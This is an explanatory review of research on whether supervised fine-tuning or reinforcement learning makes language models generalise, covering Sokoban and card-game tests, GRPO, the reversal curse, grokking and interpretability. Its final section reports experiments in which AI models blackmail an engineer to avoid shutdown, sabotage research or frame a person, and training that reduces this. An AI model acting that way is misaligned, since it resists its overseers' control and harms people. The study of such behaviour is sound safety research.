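Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that SFT models fail under a new rule because they have learned to ignore the rule in the prompt. If every training prompt says that a jack counts as 10, a model can either read the value from the prompt or memorize it. Both give the same loss, so training on these examples doesn't favor reading the prompt.

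They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt renamed them A, B, C and D. After SFT on answers without reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed moves.

Lin and colleagues then gave the model a prompt with new names but scored its answers by the old ones, and it succeeded on 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play Sokoban but was not following the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B did the same in both games. In the card game, Qwen did not, and scored only 1% by the old rule.

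Lin and colleagues fixed this by varying the prompt. For each Sokoban example, they named the moves with four random words and stated what each word meant. For the card game, they used several values for the picture cards. They also made a version of the data with a chain of thought, written by a Qwen3-8B model that they had trained with RL on the same tasks. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 7B. Its RL version started from ten steps of SFT on the chain-of-thought data.

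| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed A to D | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, as trained | Picture cards worth 5 | Picture cards worth 11 to 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100% | 73% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
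| SFT, chain of thought, varied prompts | 100% | 97% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 90% | 76% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the rule but did not help with harder puzzles, or with picture cards whose values exceeded any number in training. Written reasoning helped with both. SFT with reasoning also did about as well as RL on most of the changed rules, even with a fixed prompt. Much of the difference between answer-only SFT and RL in these games therefore comes from the reasoning. RL still did better when random symbols replaced the names of the moves, scoring 55% against 22% for SFT with reasoning.

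The comparison makes SFT look somewhat better than it is, because SFT copied reasoning that an RL-trained model had already found. RL also trained poorly in one case, where Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. For every method, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the scores. A fixed rule in the prompt also cannot explain why SFT did worse on red suits and new cities, where the rule did not change.

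### Reward or reasoning

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* compares SFT and RL on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. The study trained Qwen2.5 7B in three ways: SFT on answers alone, RL with written reasoning, and RL without it. Models were trained separately on ExploreToM, a data set that contains shortcuts, and OpenToM, in which an audit found none. Hi-ToM served as a test for the models trained on ExploreToM.

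| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM, after training on ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| SFT, answers only | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| RL, answers only | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| RL with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

When the data contained shortcuts, all the methods scored about 95% on familiar problems but did worse than the untrained model on Hi-ToM. RL rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so it doesn't stop the model from learning a shortcut that gives correct answers. Hi-ToM is an imperfect test, though, because it has its own shortcut. For a question such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks the beans are?", the answer is almost always where they were when Nathan left the scene.

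On OpenToM, RL with reasoning scored 6 points higher than SFT, but RL without reasoning scored 4 points lower than SFT, and 17 points lower on a smaller model with 3 billion weights. The fairest comparison of the objectives is between SFT and RL without reasoning, since both train the model to give only an answer, and SFT scored higher. The study did not test SFT with written reasoning, so its results cannot show whether the best method's lead came from RL or from the reasoning.

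The model trained using RL with reasoning also lost less accuracy when small edits reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". Its accuracy on OpenToM fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while the SFT model's fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. This is good evidence that its answers followed the meaning of the story more closely, though again either the reward or the reasoning could be responsible.

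The choice of problems matters for RL even when they contain no obvious shortcut. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same with data-structure tasks. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), an SFT model scored 4.8% on new combinations of operations. Starting from that model, RL on single operations reached 14.8%, while RL on chains of operations reached 42.6% with the same training budget.

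### Which problems RL learns from

RL may also generalise better because it skips some of the training problems. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the attempts at that problem. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem has no effect on the model. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers is

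$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

GRPO gets a reward signal from a problem only when the model's sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. With eight samples, the chance of this is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time, but only about 8% if it solves it 1% or 99% of the time. GRPO therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty, while SFT learns from every example.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on models that read images in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* They sorted training images into easy, medium and hard, according to whether the model labelled them correctly in all, some or none of eight attempts, then ran SFT on each group. Training a 7B model on the hard images raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%, but lowered it on artistic pictures of the same objects from 57.3% to 43.3%. Training on the medium images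 raised these to 85.5% and 58.7%. SFT on data without the hard images generalised better than RL.

This suggests that SFT does most harm when it trains a model to reproduce answers very different from those it would have produced on its own. But naming an object in a picture doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, so the result may not hold for logic or mathematics.

### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

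Comparisons of RL and SFT that use the same problems can still give SFT much less to learn from. In a typical setup, RL trains on eight attempts per problem and SFT on one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected this imbalance by training Qwen2.5 7B on a large collection of mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks.

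When trained on one correct solution per problem, SFT roughly matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks, where RL had raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%. Training on solutions written by the RL-trained copy of the same model transferred better than training on those written by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture with 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained copy worked best.

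Hou and colleagues then closed most of the gap by giving SFT as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced during training, about 39,000 in all. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number too, SFT did as well as RL. Like Tian and colleagues, they suggest that wrong solutions still contain useful steps. When 90% of the solutions in the larger data set came from the RL-trained copy, SFT generalised better than RL.

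One proposed explanation for the benefit of more data is exposure to rare solution methods. A language model labelled the methods in each solution and identified 138 in total, most of them rare. Models trained on larger data sets, which contained more of the rare methods, used those methods more often on other tasks and gave more correct answers.

Some of the gap they closed may have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with about ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing. It scored 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. A score so far below chance suggests that the model answered in the wrong format. MMLU-Pro and BBH account for more than half of RL's average gain on the twelve tasks.

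### A theorem about coverage

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler learner. Every question has *K* valid solution methods, each with its own answer, and any of these answers counts as correct. The prompt mixes clues to the methods with filler words. The network has one attention layer, and training changes only how much weight it gives to each clue. A fixed output layer already connects every clue with its answer.

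The theorem assumes that one common method dominates the SFT examples for each question, while the share of every other method shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. It also assumes that the vectors representing different words are perpendicular, that prompts are very long compared with *K*, and that training consists of a single large step. Under these conditions, models trained with either SFT or RL answer the training questions almost perfectly.

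The test prompts contain the clue to just one method, so the network has to use that method. If *p* is the method's share of the SFT examples for the question, then for large *K*

$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{SFT's error is at most of order } \frac{1}{K^3}$$

$$p \le \frac{1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{SFT's accuracy is at most } \frac{1}{2}$$

RL's error is at most of order 1/*K*³ for every method. SFT gives more weight to clues that the examples use more often. RL maximises the total probability of all valid answers, so its objective does not favour the common method.

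With 100 methods, the two thresholds are roughly 22% and 1%, and the theorem doesn't cover shares between them. Since the shares add up to 100%, at most four methods can be above the higher threshold, so the guarantee for SFT covers only a few common methods at a time. The theorem depends on these shares rather than the number of examples, so it more directly supports balancing the methods than collecting more solutions.

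The output layer of the network in the theorem already contains all the methods it needs, so training only selects which clues the network attends to. The theorem therefore assumes what the selection view holds about real models, and it does not show that SFT could teach a model a method it lacks.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Another comparison is between fine-tuning a model on some material and giving it the same material in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a set of statements and, for in-context learning, put all or a large part of the set in the prompt.

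The most famous difference is the reversal curse, described by Berglund and colleagues. A model fine-tuned on the statement that B's mother is A cannot correctly answer "Who is A's son?" Their data set describes invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description in training. The test gives the model the description and compares its probabilities for the right name and three wrong ones.

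Lampinen and colleagues found near-zero accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and near-perfect accuracy when the statements were in the prompt. Guessing would give 25%, so the fine-tuned model systematically preferred wrong answers. The training data also contained celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the model always preferred those names, whatever the description, because it had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence.

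The loss helps explain the failure. Training on a sentence with the name first raises the probability of the description given the name, but the test needs the probability of the name given the description. For a consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})\; p(\text{name})}{p(\text{description})}$$

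A language model computes each probability from a different input, and nothing in the loss requires them to obey this equation.

The gap was smaller in other tests. In-context learning still beat fine-tuning on reversed versions of 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues also used syllogisms with invented words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to choose among six statements about yomp and troff. Fine-tuning did better than chance, possibly because the model chained associated words, and in-context learning did much better than fine-tuning.

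The richest test used about 2,200 short articles on 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts followed a real hierarchy, in which dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, but invented words replaced the real ones. In-context learning did moderately better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals here, possibly because other facts in the articles pointed to the same conclusions. Neither method did well when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer every other property.

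To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draw inferences from the statements in its prompt, then added the inferences to the training data. Some rephrased or reversed a single sentence, and others combined facts from different documents. Fine-tuning on the expanded data reached similarly high accuracy on the celebrity reversals and often beat in-context learning on the other tests. The training loss was unchanged, and the additions contained only facts that followed from the original statements.

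Adding sentences to the training data doesn't necessarily teach the model to infer reversed statements. If the added sentences include the reversed statement, the model can pass the reversal test by remembering it. The model could also already reverse statements given in the prompt, but it didn't do so with facts it had learned through ordinary fine-tuning. The reversal curse is therefore better evidence about how models store facts than about whether SFT can teach a rule.

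In a preliminary experiment that tests rule learning more directly, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure resembling differentiation in calculus and tested the model on combinations of its rules that were absent from the examples. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples, and adding inferences to the training data again helped. All these results come from one model, and most use nonsense words, which may make the statements harder for the model to use in a prompt.

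### What is left for the objective

The objectives of SFT and RL are more alike than the contrast between memorising and generalising suggests. If the reward *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the update SFT would make on correct answers the model has just written. RL differs from SFT on such answers mainly because it collects new ones as the model changes. GRPO also makes wrong attempts less likely, because their rewards are below the mean.

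Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured how much these differences matter. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then report a result such as their sum. Chaudhry trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on up to 100 problems, using either GRPO, or SFT on correct solutions that the base model had written. SFT had the advantage of tuning, since Chaudhry chose the best of nine SFT configurations for each set of problems but used one GRPO recipe throughout.

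With the same problems and the same 19,200 attempts, GRPO beat SFT by 8.4 points after training on easy problems and by 9.2 points after training on a mix. The lead was 10.9 points when Chaudhry kept only problems that the base model solved some of the time. This filter did not help SFT, unlike in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. This may be because a model's own correct solutions never include problems it always fails, so the most harmful examples were already missing.

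After one round of SFT on the filtered problems, the model solved 66.9% of new test problems. After three rounds, each on solutions from the latest version of the model, it solved 70.1%. GRPO reached 77.8%. Fresher data closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO, though the gain is not much larger than the differences Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on another machine.

Differences other than the objective account for some of the remaining 7.7 points. GRPO generated new attempts 300 times, used a higher learning rate and had more attempts at the filtered problems. The two methods also learned from different solutions. Only 595 of the 7,961 SFT solutions in the mixed set were to hard problems, where GRPO gained most, rising from 29% to 58%. A set with more solutions to hard problems might have narrowed the gap.

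GRPO didn't expand the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98% of a sample of test problems at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. RL made the model reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally, as the selection view predicts. Chaudhry could not draw conclusions about problems harder than those in training, because too many of the GRPO models' answers hit the length limit.

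*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolates the value of fresh data more directly by using the SFT loss in both conditions. The goal was to shorten a model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy. SFT on newly sampled answers achieved this, while SFT on a fixed set shortened the answers less and lowered accuracy substantially.

Differences in data can explain most of the gap between SFT and RL in these studies. SFT matched or beat RL when Lin and colleagues varied the prompts and added reasoning, and when Hou and colleagues matched the number of solutions. On shortest-path problems, RL never beat the best SFT network. In Chaudhry's result, the objective could account for up to about 8 points on one artificial task. However, the data that let SFT match RL came largely from models already trained with RL. SFT can teach a general method of solving problems if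 the examples demonstrate it. RL can find such examples itself if the model sometimes succeeds and no shortcut earns the same reward.

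## What changes inside a fine-tuned model

Almost all the evidence so far comes from models' answers, which can look the same whether a model uses a rule or a shortcut. Examining the model's internal computation could show which one it uses. Researchers have done this for small networks trained on invented facts, identifying the step at which an inference fails. There is much less evidence of this kind for fine-tuned language models.

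### Probes, patches and circuits

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three questions about activations, each studied with its own tool: whether they encode a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm leads from input to output.

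A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. If *h* is the activation, a linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

where *W* and *b* are fitted on labelled examples. One could train a probe to tell whether the second premise of a syllogism begins with "all". If it succeeds on new problems, the activations contain that information. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that this does not show that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. The probe can also learn a shortcut of its own, by detecting something that merely goes with the property. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its success says little about the model.

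An activation patch tests what an activation causes. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the answer changes, the activation influenced it. A related test removes whatever a probe reads. If *w* is the direction the probe uses, the edited activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

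If accuracy falls after an edit removes information from the model, this suggests that the model needed that information, provided the edit removed nothing else. An unchanged score is only weak evidence that the model didn't need it, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together carry out a computation. It is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the model runs on activations from an altered input. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. The unexplained part matters because a model with a circuit that follows the rule on most problems could still use a shortcut on the rest.

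### Memorising first, composing later

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of what happens inside a model when it generalises or fails to. The team trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch rather than fine-tuning existing models, but the training was similar to SFT in that the networks learned by predicting the last token of each example.

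Wang and colleagues trained a network to combine two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964, with Michelle as the bridge between the two facts. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts about each entity. In training, the network saw every fact individually, along with many combinations of facts drawn from 95% of the total. The other 5% appeared only individually. New combinations of facts from the 95% tested in-distribution generalisation, and combinations of facts from the 5% tested whether the network could apply the rule to any fact it knew.

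The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new in-distribution combinations had reached at most 9.2%. With roughly 50 times as much training, that accuracy became almost perfect. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. On combinations of held-out facts, the network showed no sign of success even after two million steps.

To see why, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with those from runs in which they had changed one input token. They also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into the token it would produce as output. They found a two-stage circuit in which the lower layers looked up the first fact and stored the bridge, and the upper layers used the bridge to look up the second fact.

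The bridge, the intermediate step of a correct inference, was already readable in the network's activations when grokking began, but patching the activation that held it had very little effect on the answer then. The effect grew as the network learned to generalise. Early on, someone who only read the activations would have found the bridge even though the network was mostly recalling memorised answers.

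Wang and colleagues explain the change by the cost of storage. Suppose there are *A* single facts and *φ* combinations per fact in the training data. A network that memorises everything and one that composes facts must store about

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = (1+\varphi)A \qquad N_{\text{compose}} \le 2A$$

facts. The second figure is 2*A* because the upper layers need their own copy of the facts. With nine combinations per fact, memorising takes at least five times as much storage. Training included weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and so favours cheaper solutions. As this account predicts, generalisation came faster with more combinations per fact, while adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. The argument resembles the one from Marty and colleagues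 about description length, but here the rule is the cheaper solution and therefore wins in the end.

The second copy also explains the failure on held-out facts. A fact reached the upper layers only if it had served as the second step of some training combination, and the held-out facts never had. The network still found the right bridge for these questions, but its upper layers did not contain the fact needed for the second step. When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper halves of the network share their weights, it learned to combine held-out facts, though much more slowly than it learned to combine the other facts.

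The network learned to compare facts without any such change. It was taught the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to compare the values for two of them. It again generalised late, but it also succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The lower layers looked up both values in parallel, so the network needed only one copy of each fact, and the upper layers compared the values.

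The circuits suggest that the network learned a real procedure for both comparing and composing, but that the two procedures could access different facts. The network still did not generalise systematically in composition, so someone who saw only its answers might conclude that it had learned a rule for comparing but only a pattern for composing.

Fine-tuned language models show a similar weakness, though the cause is less clear. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on invented facts and asking it to combine two of them without a chain of thought. The model failed completely when the two facts came from separate training documents. It answered some questions correctly when related facts had appeared together in training documents, or when the facts were in the prompt. Where the model stores facts could explain these results, but the experiments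 do not establish that it does.

### Whether the circuit works on new facts

A network that has learned to combine facts should be able to use a new fact as soon as it learns it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transformers whose layers share weights, the design that had helped with held-out facts. It used the same kind of data, with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, and left 5% of the facts out of the combinations.

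The first comparison used three training sets, and the test questions always combined two held-out facts. One set had no combinations with held-out facts. Another added pairs that combined each held-out fact needed for the test with an ordinary fact, keeping the held-out fact in the same position, first or second, as in the test. The last added only the pairs with the held-out fact in second position.

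| Training combinations with held-out facts | Late or early success | Bridge readable in the middle layers | After fine-tuning, new fact as first step | After fine-tuning, new fact as second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Late, stable after 1,000,000 steps | Yes | Often works at once | Fails |
| Held-out fact in either position | Early, within 300,000 steps | Yes | Often works at once | Fails |
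| Held-out fact in second position only | Late | No | Fails | Fails |

The first two networks reached the same solution, although one took far longer. He and colleagues conclude that grokking extended a way of reasoning the network already had. The network had formed the two-step path early, for facts it often saw in combination, and the long training gradually connected the other facts to it. A sudden late rise in accuracy does not guarantee a two-step computation, since the third network showed such a rise without a readable bridge.

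They then fine-tuned each network on 2,000 new facts about the old entities, mixed with 8,000 old facts and combinations of those old facts. This is the part of the experiment most like SFT. When a new fact was the first step of a question, the first two networks could often find the bridge and complete the inference immediately. When a new fact was the second step, these networks found the bridge but could not give the answer. Learning to do so took another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts.

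Sharing weights between layers should have made a second copy of the facts unnecessary, so storing facts in separate layers cannot be the whole explanation. The network may have learned to look up a new fact from the entity's name in the question, but not from the internal representation of that entity that the first step produces. *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* similarly found that success on the second step depended on which kinds of combinations were in the training data.

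He and colleagues identified the two-step path by reading the bridge with the logit lens, so the third network might hold the bridge in a form that the lens cannot read. But that network also fails on every use of new facts, which makes their interpretation more plausible. The first two networks clearly fall between a shortcut and a rule, because they compute the intermediate entity, but the computation works for new facts in only one of the two positions.

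### The same examples learned in two ways

The internals of large pretrained models are harder to analyze, but researchers can compare how the same model represents a task after learning it in different ways. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats in-context learning and SFT as two learning algorithms and gives them the same examples in the same order.

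Confavreux and colleagues mainly used Llama 3 8B. They gave the model two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it had to answer "Baz" or "Rud". If the pairs are plotted as points, a straight line separates the two labels. When the line is at 45 degrees, the label depends on which number is larger. The model received up to 200 examples of each label and was tested on all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy was similar for both methods.

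The model made different mistakes with in-context learning than after SFT. With few examples in the prompt, it tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with an example. It also drew the boundary too close to the diagonal, as if the task were to find the larger number. After SFT, the model was also biased, but less strongly towards the diagonal. With in-context learning, the model also took a shortcut when the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, giving the same answer for every pair, including pairs that the prompt had labelled the other way. Lampinen and colleagues found that in-context learning often generalised better than fine-tuning, but it evidently does not always learn the intended rule.

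Confavreux and colleagues then measured how similar the activations were for different pairs. After SFT, the activations had collapsed by the middle layers into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. In-context learning preserved many more differences between the pairs. The collapse also appeared in Qwen3 8B, and it was weaker with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices.

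They suggest that the collapse may explain why SFT sometimes generalises less well, but acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. We cannot tell from the collapse whether the model learned a rule. Only the side of the line matters in this task, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly could also discard everything else. A model that relied on a shortcut could produce two equally neat groups, separated by the shortcut cue instead. The collapse may matter more for another task, such as judging how far a point is from the line, because the model would then need the details it has suppressed.

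### Measuring what SFT changed

Comparing a model with itself before and after SFT seems more direct, but the size of the difference depends on how it is measured. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including MultiNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations stayed at 0.96 or higher (an angle of about 16 degrees or less) in all the layers measured.

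Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation with a few features chosen from a large dictionary. In a late layer, the similarity of these descriptions fell to 0.557 after training on MultiNLI, or an angle of about 56 degrees. The contrast may come from the autoencoder rather than from a large hidden change in the model. Its features switch off completely below a threshold, so small changes in the activation can alter the description considerably. Its dictionary also came from the model before SFT and may fit the new activations less well. We can't tell from either number whether the changes concern logic, topic or style.

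When a language model writes, it repeatedly reuses activations stored from the prompt. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied these activations from fine-tuned models into their unmodified counterparts, testing 12 narrow tasks on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. This was usually enough to make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one for habits such as always answering in German or writing out a chain of thought even when told not to. Skills such as extracting structured records or converting English requests into a formal notation mostly did not transfer, because they depended on the changed weights while the model was writing its answer.

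For the habits, Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning acts like a learned signal in the prompt that activates something the original model can already do. This supports the selection view for conventions of style. The results for the skills count against any version of that view in which SFT only activates an existing ability at the start, but they don't show whether the weights now contain a rule. The pattern also depends on the training method. Models relied less on the stored activations when training used higher learning rates or updated all the weights.

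### A logical subspace

If a model represents logic separately from wording, an English proof and a symbolic version of it should have something in common inside the model. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for it in models that their developers had already trained, without fine-tuning them further. They ran each model on pairs of proofs from PrOntoQA, an artificial benchmark, and averaged the activations over each proof. If the rows of *X* hold the averages for the English proofs and those of *Y* the averages for the symbolic ones, the method finds directions *a* and *b* that maximise

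$$\operatorname{corr}(Xa,\; Yb)$$

After repeating this for 32 pairs of directions, they took the directions on the English side as the shared subspace. To test its effect, they strengthened the part of each activation that lies in it while the model reasoned:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{Ph}{\lVert Ph \rVert}$$

Here *P* keeps only the part of *h* inside the subspace, and *λ* sets the strength of this kind of intervention, called steering. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the subspace from PrOntoQA kept fixed. LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor contain exam-style logic questions, while HellaSwag tests everyday common sense.

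| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, multiple choice | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| LogiQA 2.0, does the statement follow? | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| ReClor | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| HellaSwag | 65.2% | 65.0% |

The gains from steering transferred from artificial proofs to exam questions, while common-sense performance barely changed. On the artificial proofs themselves (PrOntoQA), random directions gave no consistent gain and steering in the opposite direction sharply reduced accuracy, so the result is not just an effect of disturbing the model.

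A gain of three questions in a hundred is still weak evidence for a general rule of inference. The two versions of a proof share subject matter as well as logic, and the method finds whatever they share. Names and concepts had a larger proportion of their activations in the subspace than negations and words such as "all" did. Steering also shortened the chains of thought that had led to wrong answers, by almost ten steps on average. In one printed example, the unsteered model reaches the key fact and then repeats itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stopping sooner, which would help on many logic questions without making any single inference more reliable.

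The subspace also predicted correctness poorly. Fang and colleagues scored each chain of thought by how much of its activations lay in the subspace. At the best layer, a correct chain outscored an incorrect one about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that steering can affect several features at once or work through an unintended route.

### What evidence of an abstraction would look like

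To apply an abstract rule, a model needs an internal variable that depends on a word's logical role, not on the word itself. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes such a variable in small transformers trained on patterns like ABA and ABB. The network should complete "sun hat" with "sun" after seeing "dog cup dog", and with "hat" after seeing "dog cup cup". Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, represented whether a token had role A or B, regardless of which token it was.

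The variable must also control the answer when researchers move it to a problem with different content. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) comes close to testing this by patching from prompts with ten examples of a pattern into prompts with one. Accuracy on the ABA pattern rose from 17% to 88%. However, the two prompts shared an example, so the patch could have carried information about particular tokens as well as the rule. The study's control is stricter because its first prompt has the same rule but entirely different tokens.

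Two-step facts allow an even sharper test. Suppose a model answers "When was Barack's wife born?" by first identifying Michelle. Researchers could replace the activation that represents Michelle with the one that represents Paul in "Where was Anna's brother born?" If the model follows the rule, it should now give the year of Paul's birth. Neither original question has that answer, so the patch cannot have worked by carrying over a finished answer. The swap should also work for facts the model has never combined before, where the networks of He and colleagues would often fail.

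Patching activations can test for a shortcut in the same way. If patching an activation that encodes the number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem changes the model's answer, the model is using that number as a cue, even if it also has a circuit for the correct inference.

Researchers would have to repeat these tests on the base model, with new names, wordings and lengths, before crediting SFT with an abstraction. If the swaps already work there, SFT has at most made the model use the circuit more often. If they work only after fine-tuning, SFT has built something new, possibly from existing parts, like the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found. None of the studies above runs all of these tests on a language model fine-tuned for reasoning.

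## Whether examples of good conduct teach the principle behind them

Developers also use SFT to teach models how to behave, with example answers that might show a model refusing to help with a crime or admitting that it is unsure. A model that imitates these examples may have learned why the behaviour is right, or only what the examples look like. This stage of training can matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared two finished Gemini models with versions that had received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only versions behaved very similarly to the finished models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat, although the researchers caution that other model families may differ.

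### Right actions with and without reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They staged scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

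The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios very like the test, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Although every example showed the right action, the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, which told the model to think carefully about its role and to act openly within the rules, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers showed the same restraint but gave ethical reasons for it, and the rate dropped to about 3%.

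The most efficient data set looked much less like the test. In its transcripts, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. For example, a security architect at a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant only gives advice, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it.

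| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, right action with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with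 the newer methods.

The advice data's success is good evidence that a model can learn something more general than its examples, because the advice and the test share an ethical question but little of their form. It is weaker evidence that the stated reasons made the difference. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step the rate was 19%, but the rewriting could have improved the judgement, tone and explanation together. The staged scenarios also measure only harmful actions, so a model that had just become more passive would do well on them too.

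### Documents, stories and a change of name

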